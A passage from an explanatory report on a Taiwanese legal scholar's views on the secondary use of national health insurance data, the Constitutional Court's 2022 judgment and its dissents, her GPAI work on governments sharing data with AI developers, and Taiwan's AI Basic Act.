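| Supervision | The agency holding the data must not decide alone | Independent supervision missing, which risks unconstitutionality |

According to the official summary, *憲法法庭111年憲判字第13號判決摘要* (2022), the Taiwan Constitutional Court set a three-year deadline for new laws on supervision, the statutory basis and the opt-out. If the legislature missed the deadline for the opt-out, people could demand that the insurer stop the secondary use of their data.

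The Court accepted Liu's argument for strict scrutiny but upheld the PDPA clause she had challenged. The majority held that medical research served an especially important public interest. It also considered de-identification sufficient if an ordinary person without additional information could not identify the patient using available technology at reasonable cost.

Justice Hwang Jau-yuan (2022) argued in a partial dissent, *憲法法庭111年憲判字第13號判決部分不同意見書*, that the majority had applied strict scrutiny in name only. Four other justices joined the dissent. He wrote that the insurer deleted only names and addresses and replaced other identifying details with codes, while one American standard for health data requires removing eighteen kinds of information. He also thought it inconsistent to uphold a clause with no opt-out while finding the lack of an opt-out unconstitutional. His criticism of the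 clause was close to Liu's, but he agreed with the majority that its wording was clear enough.

Hwang responded to the agencies' fear of biased samples by noting that about 5.4 percent of people had opted out in Britain and that Taiwan's insurer already offered researchers a sample of two million people. The comparison with that sample is weaker than it looks because, as the insurer's lawyer had told the court, officials balanced it by age, sex and other characteristics, and nobody can do that for people who opt out. Hwang also acknowledged that the applicants had shown no case of serious, widespread harm from the research use.

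Other justices thought the judgment went too far. Justice Tsai Tzung-jen (2022), joined by two colleagues, disagreed with the opt-out ruling in *憲法法庭111年憲判字第13號判決部分協同、部分不同意見書*. Justice Wu Chen-huan (2022) objected in *憲法法庭111年憲判字第13號判決部分不同意見書* that nobody had asked the court to rule on independent supervision across all of data protection law.

### Independent supervision and the new laws

Liu argued only briefly for independent supervision. She said that the agency that collects and holds the data should not have sole power to decide who may use them, and that the law should provide procedures for making and supervising these decisions. In answering the justice's question about scale, she also mentioned the data protection officers that the GDPR requires in public bodies. In 2021 she and her co-authors had suggested a privacy office or an advisory committee. None of these is a separate national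 regulator, so the Personal Data Protection Commission resulted more from the court's warning than from her proposals.

Hwang argued more fully for an outside body. He wrote that a research ethics committee examines a study's plan but does not supervise the database and has no power to investigate afterwards. A regulator could set rules for de-identification, control links between databases and punish serious breaches. He thought the lack of a regulator was already unconstitutional, because the court had called for organisational safeguards seventeen years earlier.

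The legislature amended the PDPA in 2023 to make the planned commission the authority responsible for the act, and amended it again in November 2025. The commission also needs an organic statute to establish it, but its powers over agencies and companies have to come from the PDPA or another authorising statute. Liu had drawn the same distinction between organic and authorising statutes in the insurance case.

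The insurer began accepting opt-out requests on 12 August 2025, three years after the judgment. On 2 December, the legislature passed a separate law on the insurance data, the Ministry of Health and Welfare's *National Health Insurance Data Management Act* (2025). The act was promulgated on 19 December and lets the cabinet decide when it takes effect. It is unclear whether, by late 2026, the cabinet had set that date or the legislature had passed the law setting up the commission.

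The new act lets people withdraw all or part of their data from secondary use. The Taipei Times reported that people who do not opt out within 30 days of the act taking effect are treated as having consented, though they can still opt out later. According to the National Health Insurance Administration's *全民健康保險資料管理條例 QA* (2025), government agencies may still use the data of people who have opted out if a law expressly allows it or an urgent danger makes it necessary. Treating silence as consent makes Liu's point about notification more important, because people who have never heard of the scheme cannot decide whether to opt out.

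The act also addresses part of her complaint about clarity by defining pseudonymised data as data that cannot identify a person without additional information, which the holder must store separately and protect. It is weaker on supervision. A council will advise on policy, review safeguards and handle disputes over access and opt-outs. At least three quarters of its members must be experts, representatives of human rights and patient groups, or other impartial people from outside government. But the health ministry appoints them, and it also holds and uses the data.

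## What has she said about governing AI, and about Taiwan's AI Basic Act?

When Liu advised the Constitutional Court in 2022, she also belonged to the data governance working group of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI). France and Canada had proposed this intergovernmental body, which started in 2020 with fifteen members. Taiwan is not a member, but experts could apply in their own right. In her career statement, Liu writes that GPAI chose fifteen such experts worldwide in its first open selection in 2021, and that she took part as an expert from Taiwan.

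In 2022 she also joined AI Connect, a programme run by the US State Department and the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. It consisted of webinars and regional workshops on responsible AI, so her membership does not mean she advised the US government.

As a nominee to the Constitutional Court in August 2024, Liu argued that her GPAI experience would help the court protect rights in the age of AI. She called this task "digital constitutionalism" (數位憲政主義), but did not explain in her statement how the court should decide a case about AI.

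### Sharing government data with AI developers

From early 2023, Liu and Jhalak Kakkar of the Centre for Communication Governance led a GPAI project to help governments decide whether and how to share their data with AI developers, and to make more public data available to those developers. The project started from the assumption that some sharing was desirable, whereas Liu's work for the court had concentrated on limiting the state's reuse of data.

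The project's main report was *The Role of Government as a Provider of Data for Artificial Intelligence* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024). Liu helped steer the research but did not write the report, so its conclusions are not necessarily hers. She had brought Academia Sinica's information law centre into the project, and two of the report's nine authors came from the centre.

One of the report's cases was a 2015 agreement under which Britain's National Health Service gave the AI company DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients to develop an app for diagnosing acute kidney injuries faster. The two organisations did not follow the existing data safeguards, and the project led to a public backlash and sanctions from oversight bodies.

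Taiwan's Health Passbook, a government app, lets people choose which outside companies may receive their health data. The government checks the companies but does not itself give them the data. This gives people the choice that Liu found missing from the health insurance database. But developers receive data only from people who use the app and agree to share, so it could not replace a database of the whole population for every kind of research.

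Adams and colleagues proposed eight principles. Four concern when governments should share data: the sharing should benefit the public, the AI systems should have accountability mechanisms, people should participate in decisions about their data, and the arrangement should treat people fairly. The other four concern how to share it, and cover transparency, security, human rights and data minimisation, which means using no more personal data than the purpose requires.

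The principle of participation is close to Liu's demand that people control their data, but it is less definite, because a government could consult patients about a project and still refuse to let them withdraw. According to GPAI, the project ended in November 2024 with a practical tool and a checklist for governments.

### The data gaze, trust and consent

In her 2022 opinion to the court, Liu reported other scholars' concerns about the "data gaze" (資料凝視), citing David Beer's book of that name. The term describes how organisations assemble a picture of a person from data and then judge the person by it. The scholars warned that this could misrepresent people and turn them into objects, which would weaken their autonomy and damage the institutions that give autonomy its meaning.

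Suppose a man takes a drug that doctors prescribe for both epilepsy and bipolar disorder, and a company uses software to infer that he has bipolar disorder. Every record the software used may be accurate, in which case a right to correct the records would not help him. He would need to know about the inference and be able to challenge it. This is one reason Liu insists that people should be able to follow how others use their data, even after consenting to its collection.

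At the end of the opinion, she recommended making trust the basis for sharing and reusing personal data, either through a separate law or by amending the existing one. She thought that research could develop soundly only if the public trusted the arrangements. In her reading, European legislators gave people the right to object to some uses of their data under the GDPR because research needed public trust. She also wrote that the state should find workable ways for people to benefit, directly or indirectly, from research on their data.

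Her claim about trust is partly empirical, but she supported it with legal scholarship and gave no figures on how people behave under different rules. The low British opt-out rate that Justice Hwang later cited shows that most people may stay in a database when they can leave, but not why they stay. Some may trust the researchers, while others may never have heard of the scheme.

Liu mentioned dynamic consent as one model Taiwan could learn from. People typically use a website or app to decide which studies may use their data, and they can change their decisions later. A patient might allow cancer research but refuse commercial studies. The system must pass each decision to everyone who holds the data, so the records must stay linked to the patient in some way. Dynamic consent can therefore work with pseudonymised data, but patients cannot withdraw truly anonymised records.

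Dynamic consent also demands more of people than the opt-out right that Liu asked the court to require. If it requires people to actively agree, those who ignore the request drop out of the study, and the samples could become more biased than the health ministry already feared. Liu did not discuss this problem or say that the insurance database should adopt dynamic consent.

Data trusts appear only in a footnote to the opinion, where Liu cited a February 2022 GPAI report as evidence of growing international agreement on data governance. She did not argue for data trusts herself. In a data trust, trustees manage data, or people's rights over it, for a group and have a duty to act in the group's interest. A researcher would negotiate with the trustees instead of approaching each person. People would not have to judge many requests themselves, but they would depend on the trustees' judgement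 and need some way to hold the trustees to account.

### Her lecture on the draft AI Basic Act

Angle Publishing, a legal publisher, lists Liu as one of fifteen authors for *法律思維與制度的智慧轉型*, a volume on AI and law edited by Lee Chien-liang (李建良). Her known comments on Taiwan's AI legislation come from a lecture at National Cheng Kung University on 15 May 2025. In her slides, *AI法制的現在與未來* (Liu, 2025), she discussed the draft AI Basic Act that the National Science and Technology Council proposed in July 2024.

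She asked whether Taiwan had properly identified the legal disputes that AI was causing, and whether officials understood the foreign rules they were following. She also asked whether the government only wanted short-term technical fixes for long-term problems. She then compared the draft with legislation in South Korea and Japan, as it stood at the time:

| | South Korea | Japan | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
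| Legislation | Act of December 2024, to take effect in January 2026 | Cabinet bill of February 2025 | Draft of July 2024 |
| High-risk AI | Assessment and notice duties for "high-impact" systems | No special category | Ministries to develop risk categories |
| Generative AI | Duties to notify users and label output | Guidelines and self-regulation | No specific rules |
| Enforcement | Correction orders and fines of up to 30 million won | Existing ministries and laws | Existing laws |

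Liu found that the provisions on ethics and human rights in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had no concrete effect. They did not explain how to put each right into practice or how to weigh it against the relaxation of other rules. Japan set out these principles mostly in policy documents, while South Korea and Taiwan put them into legislation. By her account, this difference mattered less than it seemed, because a principle in a statute can also fail to create an enforceable duty.

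She described the Taiwanese draft as merely declaratory and said that, even if it passed, it would need authorising statutes or at least guidelines. She made a similar argument about health insurance data. Guidelines can help companies understand their duties, but under statutory reservation they could not let a ministry restrict what companies do. Liu suggested as a model the EU's AI Act, which sets different duties for different levels of risk.

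She also found it unclear which body would be in charge. The science council had written the draft, but the government later chose the Ministry of Digital Affairs to lead. She warned that governance could become inefficient if Taiwan and South Korea did not clearly divide responsibilities among existing agencies.

Liu noted that none of the three countries had simply exempted AI from data protection law, but she expected pressure to loosen the rules. South Korea's data protection commission was drafting amendments to make AI development easier, and Japan's was considering whether developers could collect some sensitive data without prior consent.

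### Her conditions for using government data

Liu accepted that government data, including personal data, could be an important resource for training AI. She proposed these rules:

- Developers may use data that the government has already published.
- They may use unpublished data that are not personal if this does not endanger particular interests.
- For personal data, the government must meet the constitutional requirements for reuse, which she summarised as anonymisation and control by the people concerned.
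- An independent body must check these conditions and assess the risks.

The first rule is surprising because she has criticised the published motorway toll data, from which someone might still recognise a driver. If publication alone made data available for training, AI developers could also use data that an agency should not have released. Her rule would be safer if the independent body also reviewed published datasets that describe individuals.

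The third rule is hard to apply as she stated it. Once an agency has truly anonymised the data, nobody can find a particular person's record to remove it. People can still control the use of their data if they can refuse before the agency anonymises it. If she meant that they could also withdraw later, the agency would have to keep a link between each person and their record, so the data would only be pseudonymised.

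The demand for an independent body goes further than her court opinion, where she said the agency holding the data should not decide alone about their use.

### Sovereign AI

Liu connected the need for training data with "sovereign AI", a country's effort to develop AI under its own control. She asked why governments were adopting an idea promoted by a particular company, referring to Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia. But she did not reject the idea. She said a local model could handle Traditional Chinese better, and that Taiwanese police could not simply adopt a crime prediction model built for the United States.

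She considered the objection that a government could put its own ideology into a model and so influence what people learn and discuss. In response, she proposed regulating the whole process, from obtaining data to using the finished system. The objection is stronger in one respect for a state model than for a private one, because the same government would build the model and write its rules. Independent review of the training data would address only part of this risk.

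Another objection was that no country has all the computing power, data, skilled workers and semiconductor materials it needs. Liu recommended "digital solidarity" (數位連帶), in which countries share complementary resources. She also suggested that Taiwan might forbid its chipmakers to take their most advanced processes abroad, limiting their overseas plants to the previous generation. That could protect Taiwan's bargaining position, but partner countries might think it contradicts solidarity. She presented these as preliminary ideas and did not work out how the two policies would fit together.

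### The enacted AI Basic Act

The legislature passed the Act on 23 December 2025, as the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading* announced. The president promulgated it on 14 January 2026. Liu's known comments are about the earlier draft, so the comparisons between her arguments and the final text are this report's.

In Article 2 of the AI Basic Act, the legislature made the National Science and Technology Council the formal lead. The cabinet's bill of August 2025 had named the Ministry of Digital Affairs, according to PPC Land's *Taiwan drafts AI Basic Act amid chip dominance and regulatory gaps*. Under Article 16, the digital ministry still develops the framework for classifying risks, and each sector's ministry writes its own rules within it. Liu's concern about divided responsibility still applies, because a company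 may have to deal with several authorities.

Her description of the draft as declaratory also largely fits the final text. The Act contains no penalties, and under Article 16 authorities are to restrict or prohibit harmful uses "in accordance with laws and regulations". Chang Chung-hsin's law journal article on the Act and intellectual property, *人工智慧基本法與智慧財產權之保護* (2026), likewise classes it as soft law. The Act does not mention generative AI by name, though its transparency principle calls for suitable disclosure or labelling of AI output.

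The privacy principle in Article 4 requires the government to protect personal data and apply data minimisation, but also to promote the opening and reuse of "non-sensitive" data, within the limits of constitutional privacy. The Act does not define "non-sensitive". If officials take it to mean everything outside the PDPA's list of sensitive data, it would include records of where people drive. Under Interpretation No. 603, however, courts must also consider whether apparently ordinary data can easily be combined into a detailed file on a person.

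Article 13 requires the government to set up mechanisms for sharing and reusing data. On Liu's reading of the 2005 ruling, this instruction would be too vague to authorise an agency to give AI developers a large database of medical records.

Under Article 14, ministries must consult the data protection authority on avoiding unnecessary use of personal data and on building privacy protection into AI systems from the start. This is weaker than the independent check Liu proposed, because the article does not require the authority's approval. Article 19 requires the government to assess risks when it uses AI for its own work, but it does not clearly cover an agency that only supplies data to an outside developer.

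Liu had also asked how officials should weigh rights against the relaxation of rules. Under Article 11, which partly answers her question, authorities should favour new technologies and services if laws conflict over AI, provided they respect the principles in Article 4. This makes privacy a limit on the preference for innovation, but officials must still decide what that limit means in a particular case.

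Much now depends on the ministries' detailed rules. The national AI committee that the Act created first met on 23 June 2026, when the digital ministry was still working on the risk framework, according to IFLR's *From principles to practice*. Article 18 gives the government until January 2028, two years after the Act took effect, to change laws that conflict with it and fill gaps in the law.
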